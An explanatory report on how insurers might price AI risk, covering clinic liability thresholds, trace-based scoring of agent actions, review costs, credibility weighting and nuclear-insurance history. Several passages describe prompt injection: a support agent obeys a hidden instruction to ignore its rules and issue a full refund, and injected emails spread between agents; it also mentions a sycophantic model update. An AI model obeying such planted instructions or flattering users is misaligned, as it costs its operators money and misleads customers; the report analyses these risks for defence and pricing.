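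The contract also assumes that the insurer knows what each error costs. Under the rule, the clinic flags the same 300 patients for any value of L between $10,800 and $38,800, but the expected cost of missed cancers rises from $324,000 to $1,164,000 over that range. An insurer with only a rough idea of claim sizes can therefore recommend a sound threshold and still get the price badly wrong.

### What a liability threshold means for patients

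Minimising liability does not necessarily minimise harm, because most patients who are harmed never sue. L can therefore be far smaller than the harm a missed cancer does to the patient. L also depends on the law. If a state capped damages so that each claim cost $250,000 instead of $500,000, L would fall to $10,000 and the best threshold would rise to 10.7%. The clinic would then stop following up the 200 women with a 10% chance of cancer, and would miss 20 more cancers a year.

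Using a separate L for each patient would make this worse. American courts usually award damages for lost earnings, so a missed cancer tends to cost more when the patient is young and well paid. If L were $40,000 for a high earner and $10,000 for a retired woman, the clinic would flag the high earner at a 3% chance of cancer and clear the retired woman at 10%. An insurer or regulator could prevent this by requiring a single threshold for all patients.

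An insurer that ignores false positives creates the opposite problem. A liability insurer rarely pays for follow-up tests, so its value of K may be close to zero. With K = $10, the rule gives a threshold of 0.05%, and the clinic would have to flag every patient. Nearly 9,900 healthy women would have needless tests, some of them biopsies, to find the last few cancers. Doctors already practise a milder form of this, known as defensive medicine, when they order unnecessary tests for fear of lawsuits.

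Both problems shrink if doctors or regulators set the threshold according to the harm to patients and the insurer only prices the result. Suppose a missed cancer costs the patient $200,000 in lost health, and a false positive costs $2,000, including the worry. The threshold would be a 1% chance of cancer, so the clinic would flag the 700 women with a 3% chance and find 21 more cancers a year. But as in the strict mandate example, the clinic would pay $815,000 for the extra follow-ups and save only $568,000 on its premium. Someone else, such as the patients' health insurers, would have to cover the other $246,000.

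## How would an insurer price an AI agent that takes actions?

The clinic's model could make only two kinds of error, and the insurer could put a cost on each. An AI agent can edit files, send messages and move money, and the cost of a wrong action depends on where the agent acts. The same model running the same command might delete a test copy of a database, which does no harm, or the only record of what customers have paid, which may ruin a company.

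The name of the model is a poor basis for a price because the risk depends more on how much authority the customer has given the agent. *Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) gives the example of a foundation model that is a modest risk when it drafts text under supervision and a much larger one inside a payment system.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a pricing method. The insured unit is an episode, which combines one customer, one task and the trace of what the agent did. An insurer can't see a trace before the agent has acted, so it sets the price using completed traces from similar work and uses the live trace only to decide whether to stop the agent.

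### Scoring a trace

A program first sorts each action in the log into a class, such as read, write, execute, message, financial or delete. Fixed rules then give the action five numbers:

- irreversibility (α), from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion
- reach (β), which grows with the number of files, records or people affected
- uncertainty (γ), or how unsure the agent is likely to be about the action
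- timing (δ), or how far into the task the action comes
- attribution (ε), or how clearly the log would show that the agent caused a loss

For coding work, the action's score is

r = α × (0.35 s(β) + 0.25γ + 0.15δ + 0.25ε),

where s squeezes the reach into a range from 0 to 1. Other kinds of work have other weights. In finance, attribution gets half the total, because Xu and colleagues expect disputes over responsibility to dominate those claims. Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that changes nothing scores zero.

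In the worked example, a coding agent has to repair a date-reading program and then run a migration that rewrites existing records in a live database. The agent takes ten actions.

| Action | Irreversibility | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Six searches and reads | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the date program | 0.15 | 0.081 |
| Run the tests | 0 | 0 |
| Run the migration on the live database | 0.90 | 0.621 |
| Check the database | 0 | 0 |

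The migration's score is 0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621. The agent had not tested the migration on a copy first.

The score for the whole trace, R, is 60% of the average action score plus 40% of the average over the worst fifth of actions, so that one dangerous step can't disappear among many safe ones. The ten actions average 0.0702 and the worst two average 0.351, so

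R = 0.6 × 0.0702 + 0.4 × 0.351 = 0.183.

A standard S-shaped curve converts this into a claim probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) = 13%.

Xu and colleagues calculate p as 22% at the migration because they count only the worst action, but their stated rule counts the worst two, which gives about 14%. They would stop the agent when p passes 15% during an action that is hard to undo, so the 22% figure would stop a migration that their rule allows.

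Scoring a trace by the worst fifth of its actions may be a flawed rule, because a customer could lower its score by having the agent read more files, without making the migration any safer. If the agent had read 90 more files before the same migration, the worst fifth would contain 18 harmless actions and p would drop to 5.3%, close to the 4.7% for a trace with only reads. Counting only the worst action would mostly prevent this.

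Scoring reading as zero is also debatable. When Xu and colleagues sorted 10,037 public cyber incidents by type of loss, 93% involved the exposure of private data or secrets. If an agent finds private records and copies them into a reply, finding them adds nothing to its score, so the method relies on the program recognising the reply as an external message.

### From a score to a premium

The next step brings in the customer. The expected claim is

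E[L] = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min( max(S − D, 0), M )],

where S is the size of the loss, D the deductible, M the limit and ρ the share of the loss that the policyholder keeps. The factor v, the average attribution score of the trace, is a discount for losses that would be hard to pin on the agent.

Suppose three customers run the same ten actions, so p is 13% for each. Suppose also that v is 0.8, ρ is zero, and a failed migration destroys everything the agent can reach. The asset values and contract terms below are Xu and colleagues' defaults.

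| Customer | Assets exposed | Deductible | Limit | Insurer pays if all is lost | Expected claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | $12,000 | $600 | $9,600 | $9,600 | $1,000 |
| Software company | $35,000 | $1,750 | $28,000 | $28,000 | $2,900 |
| Financial operations | $250,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $20,700 |

The financial customer's expected claim is about 21 times that of the support customer, for identical behaviour by an identical model.

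The insurer then adds loadings, as in the earlier formula. For the migration, Xu and colleagues leave out the contract terms and put the loss at $29,200. Their premium is 1.05 times the expected loss, plus 0.3 times the CVaR, plus $50, for a total of $12,324. But their CVaR of $18,327 cannot be right. If the chance of a loss is above 5%, all of the worst 5% of cases involve a loss, so the CVaR must be at least $29,200. Correcting both this and the claim probability raises the premium only to about $12,800, because the two errors nearly cancel.

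### When a human review is worth its cost

Accurately priced insurance can settle who pays for a failed migration, but it can't recover the lost records. Preventing the loss requires stopping the agent before it acts. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes building this control into the software that runs the agent. The software would compare each action that has outside consequences with a fixed safe alternative. The agent would then have to pay a charge for the extra risk, take the safe alternative, or ask a person.

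The rule for asking a person follows from comparing two totals. Without a review, the expected cost is the expected claim, E. If a review costs K and prevents a share q of the expected claim, the cost with a review is (1 − q)E + K. The review is worth having when

qE ≥ K.

Xu and colleagues state this more generally, for any control an insurer might use. A ban on dangerous commands ignores E, so it blocks deleting a worthless test copy as well as deleting a live database.

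For the migration, E is about $3,800 before contract terms, and the default cost of an engineer's review is $80, so the review pays for itself if it prevents just over 2% of the expected loss. For routine actions, whether a review is worthwhile depends heavily on q, and some evidence suggests q is low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and slipped one clearly dangerous command into the requests for approval. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. If q is 13.6%, an $80 review is worthwhile only when the expected claim is above about $590.

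People also get worse at catching dangerous commands as they review more requests. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. That drop would raise the break-even claim from roughly $470 to $1,600. Each unnecessary review therefore makes later ones less valuable, which the rule accounts for only if q falls as reviews accumulate.

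An automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the agent and was explaining its decision to make the filter the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers were also not protecting their own work, and an engineer paid $80 to examine one migration would probably do better than someone clicking through prompts. Real users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans the agent shows them, which suggests that people look harder at a few large decisions.

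Irreversible actions are rare enough that it is practical for people to review each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 sampled actions taken through the company's public interface appeared irreversible, although an AI model did the classifying. At that rate, people checking only irreversible actions would review about eight of every 1,000 actions an agent takes.

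As written, Xu and colleagues' rule counts only insured losses. In the financial example, a review that prevents the loss of the database saves the insurer $200,000 and the customer another $50,000. An insurer that considers only its own claims will therefore order too few reviews.

### Testing the prices

Xu and colleagues tested their prices on 25,000 simulated episodes. A single price for all customers differed from the expected loss by $17,700 on average, compared with $569 for the price based on traces. Under the single price, customers with little at stake overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, while financial customers received a subsidy of up to $55,000.

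The $569 figure is largely circular. Each simulated episode starts with a hidden probability of failure. The simulation adds a little noise to this probability to create the trace's risk features, and multiplies the same probability by an average loss to get the "true" expected loss. A price based on those features will therefore come close to the expected loss. The appendix also gives two different descriptions of the price's inputs. One lists only features of the trace and the type of task, and the other includes the expected loss itself, which the price is supposed to predict.

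The error from charging every customer the same price is more believable, at least in direction, because one price can't suit customers whose assets range from $2,000 to $250,000. But an insurer could correct much of that error by asking customers about their assets and tasks, without seeing any of the agent's traces.

The second test used 1,000 traces of real AI agents from *SWE-smith* (2025), a project that turns public code repositories into practice environments and generates tasks for agents. The traces had no customers, so Xu and colleagues assigned each an invented one. When they set prices without the 41 financial traces and then applied them to those traces, the average error was $1,890, compared with $6,080 for a single price. Their rules produced both the prices and the losses, so this result shows that the rules are consistent across customers, but not that they match what insurers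 would pay.

An expert checked the rules' output on 300 of these traces and left 295 labels unchanged, but the labels were already filled in, which makes agreement easier. The reasoning behind the loss got a full "yes" in only 54% of cases and a "partial" in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit does not confirm the size of the losses.

They also report that reviews and other controls cut the CVaR on the 1,000 traces by 72%, to $3,069, with interventions in 18.8% of episodes. Banning dangerous types of command reduced it only to $5,018, with interventions in 25.7%. The comparison supports choosing interventions by expected loss, but the 72% depends on an assumption about how much loss a control prevents. If no control prevented more than 13.6% of the expected claim, the CVaR could not fall by more than 13.6%, however well the insurer chose which episodes to review.

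Predicting failure is a more independent test of the score, since the coding tasks had real outcomes. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing gives 0.5. On 5,000 traces, Xu and colleagues report 0.637 for their score and 0.676 for a neural network trained on the agent's sequence of tools. They prefer their score because a claims adjuster can see how each part contributes.

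That is a reasonable trade if the loss in accuracy is small, but the trace score R has an AUC of only 0.548 on its own. Fitting the S-shaped curve cannot raise the AUC to 0.637, because a curve that always rises doesn't change the ranking of the traces. The better result must use something besides R. R alone captures 27% of the neural network's improvement over guessing, compared with the 78% that Xu and colleagues claim. A failed coding task also rarely leads to an insurance claim, because most failures just waste some of the user's time.

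The simulated insurer did not stay solvent even when its prices were accurate. With a tail charge of 0.3 times the CVaR, premiums covered claims and administration in 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising the charge to the full CVaR increased that share to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought the cover.

### Insuring a role

Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can cover an agent only in a defined role, with a fixed type of task, limited permissions and a history of comparable traces. They support this with a theorem about how much history an insurer needs before prices based on traces reliably beat a single price. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with the features scaled to a standard size, the number of past episodes is

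n ≈ d × B⁴ / Δ².

Here d is the number of features that describe a trace, B is the largest possible claim, and Δ is how much the traces would reduce the average squared pricing error if the insurer had unlimited data. A role keeps d small. With five features per action and at most ten actions, d is 50.

Suppose the software company's limit of $28,000 sets B, and traces would reduce the squared error by the square of $4,000. The formula then gives about 120,000 episodes, which a busy agent might produce in months. With a limit of $200,000 and the same other inputs, the formula would give more than 300 million. A low policy limit can therefore matter more than a narrow role.

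The theorem gives a number of episodes that is sufficient but may not be necessary. If nothing limits d, the theorem gives no guarantee, but an insurer might still find a few features that predict losses well. Xu and colleagues concede that prediction may be possible in principle, but argue that a customer has to know which activities the policy covers and an adjuster has to be able to check why a trace received its price. This practical argument is stronger than the theorem, which also assumes that episodes are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A model update or a fault shared by many customers would violate those assumptions.

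Whether a general-purpose agent can meet the condition depends on what limits it. Trout and colleagues call agents "inherently general-purpose even if developers try to restrict what actions they can take". Telling the refund agent to handle only refunds does not give it a bounded role, since a customer may persuade it to do something else. Giving it three tools, one of which rejects any refund above $200, comes much closer to bounding its role, because the agent cannot exceed the cap even if it tries.

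Coding agents are harder to limit. A tool that runs typed commands is a single entry in a list of permissions, but it lets an agent do almost anything a programmer could. About 5% of active command-line users of Anthropic's coding agent let it run any such command without asking, and another 43% have rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. Under the theorem, nearly half of these users have no insurable role to offer, although most could create one by changing their settings.

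The insurer must also notice when an agent's role expands. Trout and colleagues suggest watching the mix of the agent's work, for example whether a support agent is giving more financial advice. Xu and colleagues would have customers declare the agent's task, transaction limits and access to live systems. The insurer would change or cancel the cover if a customer moved the agent into medical, financial or legal decisions without agreement. A major new version of the model would require a new assessment.

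### Does the attribution score measure causation?

The attribution score depends mainly on the type of action. Direct writes and payments score high because they leave clear records, and advice scores low because a person may have ignored it. This is probably good enough for the failed migration, since the log shows the agent overwriting the records.

An insurer may have a clear record of an agent's action and still not know its cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent finds the customer's order, decides to pay, sends the money and tells the customer. The payment would get a high attribution score, although the agent, influenced by the message, had already decided to pay one step earlier. The cause can determine whether the insurer pays, because Xu and colleagues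 suggest excluding losses from such attacks unless the policyholder had the required safeguards.

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that nobody can distinguish a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished trace. (Both researchers work at Salesforce, which sells AI agents.) Tests of automatic blame-finding illustrate the problem. Naagarajan and Streif, cited in *ReplayRCA* (2026), found that always blaming the last step is correct 67–96% of the time on existing test sets. On failures where rerunning the agent confirmed which step was decisive, the same rule did little better than chance.

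Shah's alternative is to rerun the agent many times from each step. Suppose an insurer does 100 runs per step. The agent issues the refund in 60 of the runs that start just before the decision and in all 100 that start after it, so the decision is the last point at which the outcome could have changed. The insurer then removes the hidden instruction and reruns the agent from the beginning. The agent now issues the refund in only two runs, which is good evidence that the attack caused the loss. Shah has checked the method only on small artificial examples with known causes.

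Xu and colleagues also mention replay, but their version replaces an action with a blank one and recalculates the estimated loss probability without running the agent again. It therefore measures how much the action contributes to their formula, not what the agent would have done instead. In their simulation, leaving out attribution slightly improved the ranking of risky episodes, while leaving out irreversibility made it much worse. The attribution score is best understood as a rough guide to how easily a claim could be proved.

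A real replay can differ from the original run even when nothing was deliberately changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment and restarted them from identical copies. When they made tools fail at random in 20% of calls, 20 of the 24 restarts diverged from the original run, even though the copies agreed with one another. The saved copies left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring it removed every difference. AI models that run on a provider's servers add variation that an insurer usually can't remove, so the insurer would have to compare the results of many runs.

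For the $1.1 million refund loss in the earlier example, a few hundred reruns would cost little compared with the claim. To run them, the software company would need a saved copy of the customer's message, the agent's instructions and the state of its tools. If the hidden instruction was on a web page that its owner has since changed, as Trout and colleagues warn can happen, even a complete log of the agent's actions might not be enough to reconstruct the attack.

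## How should the price reflect what the insurer does not know?

An insurer that has worked out how an agent fails still has to estimate how often it will fail, and the year's claims can differ from that estimate. Claims vary by chance even when the insurer knows the exact failure rate. The insurer may also have the wrong rate because it has seen too few cases, or the wrong model because it has left out a cause. Uncertainty about the rate and the model is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge, and more evidence could reduce it.

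### Learning a failure rate from clean tests

Suppose an AI agent prepares company tax returns. A thousand accounting firms each use it for one large client a year, and a serious error makes the firm liable for $100,000. The insurer doesn't know θ, the probability that a return contains a serious error. It can describe its beliefs about θ with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown probability. Two numbers, f and s, set the curve's shape, and the expected error rate is f / (f + s). For each return it observes, the insurer adds 1 to f if there was a serious error and 1 to s if there wasn't.

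The insurer starts with a Beta(1, 99) distribution for the agent's error rate, as if it had seen one error in 100 returns. The expected error rate is 1%, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 3%. The insurer then runs the agent on 500 past returns with known correct answers, and the agent gets them all right. This changes the distribution to Beta(1, 599), so the expected error rate is 1 in 600, with a 5% chance that the true rate is above 0.5%. The expected claim cost per firm falls from $1,000 to $167. A single error in the tests would have made it $333.

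The clean result should surprise the insurer a little. Its starting beliefs implied five errors in 500 tests on average, and only about a 1 in 6 chance of none. The agent may be better than the insurer thought, or the tests may have been too easy.

### Tests that leave something out

The update assumes that the tested returns resemble the ones the firms will send. Suppose a fifth of the firms' clients have foreign income, and the test set contained no such returns. If skill at domestic returns reveals nothing about foreign ones, the expected error rate on foreign returns is still 1%. The overall rate is

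0.8 × 1/600 + 0.2 × 1/100 = 1/300,

so an insurer that overlooked the gap would charge half of what it needed.

More tests of the same kind make the mistake worse. After 5,000 clean domestic returns, the insurer would believe the error rate was 1 in 5,100, when its evidence supports only about 1 in 460. No number of domestic tests could bring a correct estimate of the overall rate below 1 in 500. A hundred clean tests on foreign returns would lower that estimate by as much as 1,800 extra domestic tests would.

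### A thousand policies that share one unknown rate

For a given θ, suppose that errors at different firms are independent. The number of claims on n policies then has mean nθ and variance nθ(1 − θ). Since the insurer doesn't know θ, it has to average that variance over its beliefs and add the variance of the mean itself:

Var(claims) = n E[θ(1 − θ)] + n² Var(θ).

The first term comes from chance and the second from ignorance of the rate. Before any tests, with n = 1,000, the first term is 9.8 and the second is 98. The standard deviation would be 3.1 claims from chance alone and 9.9 from ignorance alone. With both, it is 10.4, around an average of 10 claims.

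Dividing by n² gives the variance of the claim rate, meaning claims per policy:

E[θ(1 − θ)] / n + Var(θ).

As the insurer sells more policies, the chance term shrinks towards zero, but the ignorance term stays the same because it does not depend on the number of policies. If the agent is worse than the insurer believed, it is worse for every firm, so the error does not average out across firms.

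| Policies | Standard deviation of claim rate from chance | From ignorance | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 0.99% | 9.95% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1.40% |
| 1,000 | 0.31% | 0.99% | 1.04% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.99% | 0.99% |

If the firms instead used 1,000 unrelated agents, each with its own unknown rate, some agents would be worse than expected and others better, and the standard deviation of total claims would be only 3.1.

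Testing reduces the insurer's ignorance. After the 500 clean tests, if they are representative, ignorance contributes 1.7 claims to the standard deviation and chance contributes 1.3. The insurer also learns from a large book of policies. If the 1,000 untested policies produced 10 claims, the standard deviation of θ would fall from about 1 percentage point to 0.3. The insurer can use that knowledge the following year only if the agent has not changed.

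### How far to trust a customer's own record

Actuaries have long had a method for combining a customer's own short record with the experience of similar customers. They call it credibility weighting. The estimated rate is

Z × (customer's own rate) + (1 − Z) × (rate for similar customers), with Z = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of cases in the customer's record. The constant k is the chance variance of a single case divided by the variance of the true rates across customers. For the tax agent, k is 0.0098 / 0.000098 = 100. The 500 tests therefore get a weight of 5/6, and the estimate is 5/6 × 0 + 1/6 × 1% = 1/600, the same as before.

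The weight depends on how much the insurer thinks agents differ. If it believed that all agents of this kind had error rates close to 1%, it might start from Beta(10, 990). Then k is 1,000, and the 500 clean tests lower the estimate only to 1 in 150. If it believed that most agents were nearly perfect and a few were terrible, it might start from Beta(0.1, 9.9). Then k is 10, and the estimate falls to 1 in 5,100. All of these starting beliefs average 1%. With no failures in the data, the price depends heavily on an assumption the insurer made before it ran any tests.

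*Insuring Algorithmic Operations* uses this partial weighting for customers with little claims experience. For an accounting firm with five claim-free years, Z, the weight on the firm's own record, is below 5%, so that record should hardly affect its price. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers also consider the system's features, even those whose effect on losses is hard to quantify. They compare this to property insurance in fire-prone areas, where insurers consider the slope of the land, the prevailing wind and the brush around a house. Credibility weighting can help set the size of such adjustments. For example, an underwriter who thinks that restricted permissions halve losses, but gives that judgment only 50% weight, should offer a 25% discount.

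Evidence also loses credibility as a system changes. Suppose the developer updates the tax agent every quarter, and the insurer judges that each update makes earlier tests half as informative. After a year, the 500 clean tests count as 31, and the expected rate is back up to about 1 in 130. Even if the insurer ran 500 new tests every quarter and the agent never made an error, all the tests together would never count as more than 1,000.

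The insurer can check how much it discounts old results by running the old and new versions of the system on the same tax returns. If both fail on the same returns, the old results deserve more weight. Some kinds of evidence also stay useful longer than others. The cost of a tax claim depends on clients, courts and the tax authority, so ten-year-old figures for severity, adjusted for inflation, may still be useful when last year's error rate is not.

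### Pricing when several models are plausible

All of these calculations assume that the model's structure is correct. Jackson and colleagues point out that experts on catastrophic AI risks dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers in them, and that analysts usually discuss this disagreement in the narrative but leave it out of the probabilities. An insurer must set a single price, so it needs a rule for combining rival models.

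Suppose the tax agent's insurer considers these possibilities after the 500 clean tests.

| Model | Insurer's weight | Expected claim per policy |
|---|---|---|
| The tests represent real returns | 60% | $167 |
| The tests omitted foreign returns | 30% | $333 |
| A new tax law has made the tests worthless | 10% | $1,000 |

The weighted average is $300. Each model contributes $100 to it, so the least likely one matters as much as the most likely.

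Robust pricing sets a price that is adequate even if an unfavourable model is true. In its simplest form, the insurer charges for the worst model on the list, which gives $1,000. This price does not depend on how plausible that model is. Adding a model with a 5% error rate would raise the price to $5,000, even if nobody thought the model likely.

A milder version shifts weight towards the models with higher costs but penalises large shifts. The insurer multiplies each model's weight by e^(cost/c) and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The constant c reflects how much the insurer trusts its original weights. With c = $500, the weights become 39%, 27% and 34%, and the expected claim is about $497. This figure approaches the original average of $300 as c grows and the worst case as c shrinks towards zero.

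*Robust Investment-Driven Insurance Pricing and Liquidity Management* (2026) applies the same kind of penalty to a whole insurance market. Insurers in the model plan for the worst probabilities they consider credible, with a penalty that grows as those probabilities move further from their best estimate. The market price is generally higher than it would be if insurers trusted that estimate, and policyholders ultimately bear the extra cost.

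Robust pricing cannot account for a failure that appears in none of the models. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a formula that partly addresses this by estimating the chance that the next claim will be of a new type. That chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the total number of claims. If six of an insurer's 50 claims were each the only one of their type, about 12% of future claims should be of types it has never seen, and it could raise its estimate of claim frequency to match. The formula does not estimate how large those claims will be, and it assumes that future claims come from the same source as past ones.

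### Is the surcharge for ambiguity prudence or bias?

In experiments in the 1980s and 1990s, Howard Kunreuther, Robin Hogarth and colleagues asked actuaries and underwriters to price risks with the same best estimate of the probability. Experts agreed on that estimate for some of the risks but not for others. The actuaries and underwriters tended to set higher premiums when experts disagreed.

For a single tax policy, this extra charge has no basis in expected losses. The policy pays $100,000 with a probability of 1% whether θ is known to be 1% or is unknown and averages 1%, so the expected loss and the CVaR are the same in both cases.

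The surcharge makes more sense when many policies share the unknown rate. With a known 1% rate and 1,000 policies, the worst 5% of years average about 17 claims. With the Beta(1, 99) beliefs, they average about 41. Using the earlier loadings, a = 0.25 and b = 0.05, the premium per firm is $1,335 when the rate is known and $1,455 when it is unknown. Prudence therefore justifies a surcharge of about 9% in this example. The justified surcharge would be about 17% if capital cost twice as much.

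Competition gives insurers another good reason to charge more for uncertain risks. If ten insurers make honest but uncertain estimates of the same risk, the customer will probably buy from the one that underestimated it most. So an insurer should raise its price a little whenever the estimates are likely to differ widely. Ambiguous risks also attract customers who know more than the insurer does.

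The surcharge for uncertainty should depend on how many policies share that uncertainty and on the cost of capital, and it should fall as test results come in. Doubling the price of every ambiguous risk would be harder to defend. After the 500 clean tests, the premium per firm drops to about $248. An insurer that still charged $1,455 would be ignoring evidence and giving careful developers less reason to pay for tests.

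### What insurers charged for reactor accidents

Nuclear power offers a rare chance to compare insurers' prices with an engineering estimate of the same danger. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that used fault trees to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that insurers' premiums implied a rate of about 1 in 400, and that later accident data proved the insurers more accurate. (He did this research before joining AIUC.)

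Both figures are real, but they describe different events. The 1-in-400 figure comes from a 1981 report that Chernick and colleagues wrote for the NRC about insuring the cost of closing damaged reactors. They looked at insurers' premiums for accidents roughly comparable to one that shuts a reactor permanently and leaves extra contamination, which can happen without a core melt. They called the two sets of results "not strictly comparable", and their own extreme estimates ran from 1 in 750 to 1 in 200.

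The date of the premiums is a bigger problem for Trout's argument. Chernick and colleagues used prices from 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By then, American reactors had run for 416 or 517 reactor-years, depending on whether the count includes small early plants, with one accident of the relevant kind. An insurer could have reached a figure near 1 in 400 by dividing accidents by reactor-years. Premiums from 1981 cannot support Trout's claim, in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), that the pricing was remarkably accurate "at least as early as the 1970s".

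A fairer test uses premiums from before the accident. Wood (1981), in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island*, describes one that Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented at a 1973 licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers were charging $1,000 per million dollars for the last few million dollars of cover. After expenses, 58% of this was left for claims, so they would break even if an accident that large happened about once in 1,700 reactor-years. For a smaller accident, with $25 million of damage claims as at Three Mile Island, Wood calculated a break-even rate of one in 1,060 reactor-years. The Reactor Safety Study implied a rate of one in 33,000 for the same accident, which happened after about 500 reactor-years.

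One accident is limited evidence, but it is enough to favour one of two estimates this far apart. The chance of at least one such accident in 500 reactor-years is 38% at a rate of 1 in 1,060 and 1.5% at a rate of 1 in 33,000. Someone who thought the two estimates equally credible before the accident should therefore have favoured the insurers' estimate by about 25 to 1 afterwards.

However, a premium is an imperfect guide to what insurers believe. Wood notes that the insurers never stated a probability. They accepted a bet that would pay off if accidents were rarer than the break-even rate. The manager of the nuclear insurance pools said no company would tie up its money for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, so insurers who thought the largest covered accidents were ten times rarer might have charged the same. This minimum matters less for the 1-in-1,060 figure, which comes from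 a layer of cover priced above it.

The premiums might also have contained a surcharge for ambiguity, which would make the implied probability too high. Chernick and colleagues found little reason for a large one. The pools' biggest possible loss from one accident was $460 million, and they reinsured half of it abroad. The remaining $230 million was about 4% of the 1980 profits of the American insurers in the study. The liability pool's stated expenses included an allowance for catastrophes, profit and contingencies, equal to about 10% of premiums. A surcharge of that size would hardly affect a comparison between 1 in 1,060 and 1 in 33,000.

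The later evidence gives Trout less support than he claims. He cites an NRC memo, Taylor's *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident* (1992), as showing that the insurers were right. Taylor reported a downward trend in that probability since the 1970s but warned that its absolute level "has large uncertainties", and he did not discuss insurers.

An earlier study of near misses would have been a better source for Trout's argument. It used Three Mile Island and serious incidents at two other plants to put the rate of severe core damage between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 reactor-years (NRC 1982). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied that this was 30 times too high (NRC 1983). Dividing by 30 gives a range of roughly 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 7,000, close to the fault-tree estimate. The institute reasonably allowed for the expected benefit of repairs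 made since the accidents. But it also counted reactor-years up to 1982 while leaving out any near misses from 1979 to 1982, which would make any industry look safer.

Reactors worldwide had eight core-damage accidents in their first 15,000 reactor-years or so, which is about one per 1,900 reactor-years. That rate is about ten times the Reactor Safety Study's and a fifth of the rate implied by the 1981 premiums. It is very close to the rates implied by the 1973 premiums, although those rates were for accidents defined by the size of the damage claims rather than the state of the core.

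Missing branches are one likely reason the fault trees did worse, as Wood points out. The study's team conceded that it could not prove its list of accidents was complete but thought a serious omission unlikely. It gave its probabilities a range of a factor of five either way, which covered uncertainty about the numbers in the trees much better than uncertainty about the trees' structure. According to a history hosted by the NRC, the team's summary presented the low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

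Nuclear insurers protected themselves through the coverage limit as well as the price. In 1973 they offered no more than $95 million of liability cover per reactor, so their premiums don't show how likely they thought a larger disaster was.

### Pandemics, terrorism and risks missing from the price

Trout argues that insurers are competent at pricing a danger they recognise, even when its probability is very uncertain, but fail badly with dangers they have not considered. He draws this lesson from reactors and other novel risks, including cyberattacks.

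Life insurers came through the Covid-19 pandemic fairly well. They had long modelled epidemics, and European rules required them to hold capital against one. But insurers that covered lost business income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Cyber insurers also had an unexpected surge in claims, as criminals exploited public anxiety and the sudden move to working from home.

Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion, at the time the most expensive event in insurance history. Many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

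These cases do not divide as neatly as Trout suggests. Insurers knew about terrorism before September 11, because earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not imagined an attack that large. Many property insurers had also considered pandemics, and believed their policies excluded them until courts ruled otherwise. In hindsight it is easy to say that insurers had "recognised" the risks they priced well, so a more useful test would be whether an insurer had written down a scenario, estimated its cost and charged for it before the event.

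By that test, most AI cover today resembles terrorism cover before 2001, because silent policies cover AI losses without charging for them. Trout suggests scenario exercises like those in the American terrorism insurance programme, which would at least help insurers identify more dangers. An exercise would not supply a probability, but an insurer that had described a failure in advance could give it a weight, as in the tax agent's table, and set a limit it could afford. The insurers at O'Hare had charged almost nothing for terrorism, and had to choose a new price just after losing billions of dollars. Some of the 275-fold increase corrected the old price, and some was probably a surcharge for ambiguity at a time when capital was scarce.

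## What happens to the price when many policyholders depend on the same model?

The attacks of 11 September were so costly for insurers partly because one event led to claims on many policies at once. AI systems could also lead to many claims at once, through a common cause, contagion, or a court ruling.

A common cause is a single fault that reaches many customers directly. In 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because many users found it sycophantic. A similar change to the model behind a thousand refund agents could make every agent too generous on the same day. The fault can also be in an application. Trout and colleagues cite a flaw that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have leaked customer data.

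In contagion, one system's failure causes the next. For example, an email with a hidden instruction might make one company's agent forward it to other companies' agents, which then do the same. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has yet caused a major loss.

A court ruling can make insurers pay for harms they had not expected to cover. In the earlier example, a shop's chatbot costs ten customers money each year, and the insurer pays claims to four of them. If a ruling raised that to eight, the expected loss would double from $20,000 to $40,000 for every such shop, whichever model it used. The insurer might also owe four more claims for each earlier year that customers could still sue over, long after it had set the price for those years. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse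 in the 1980s.

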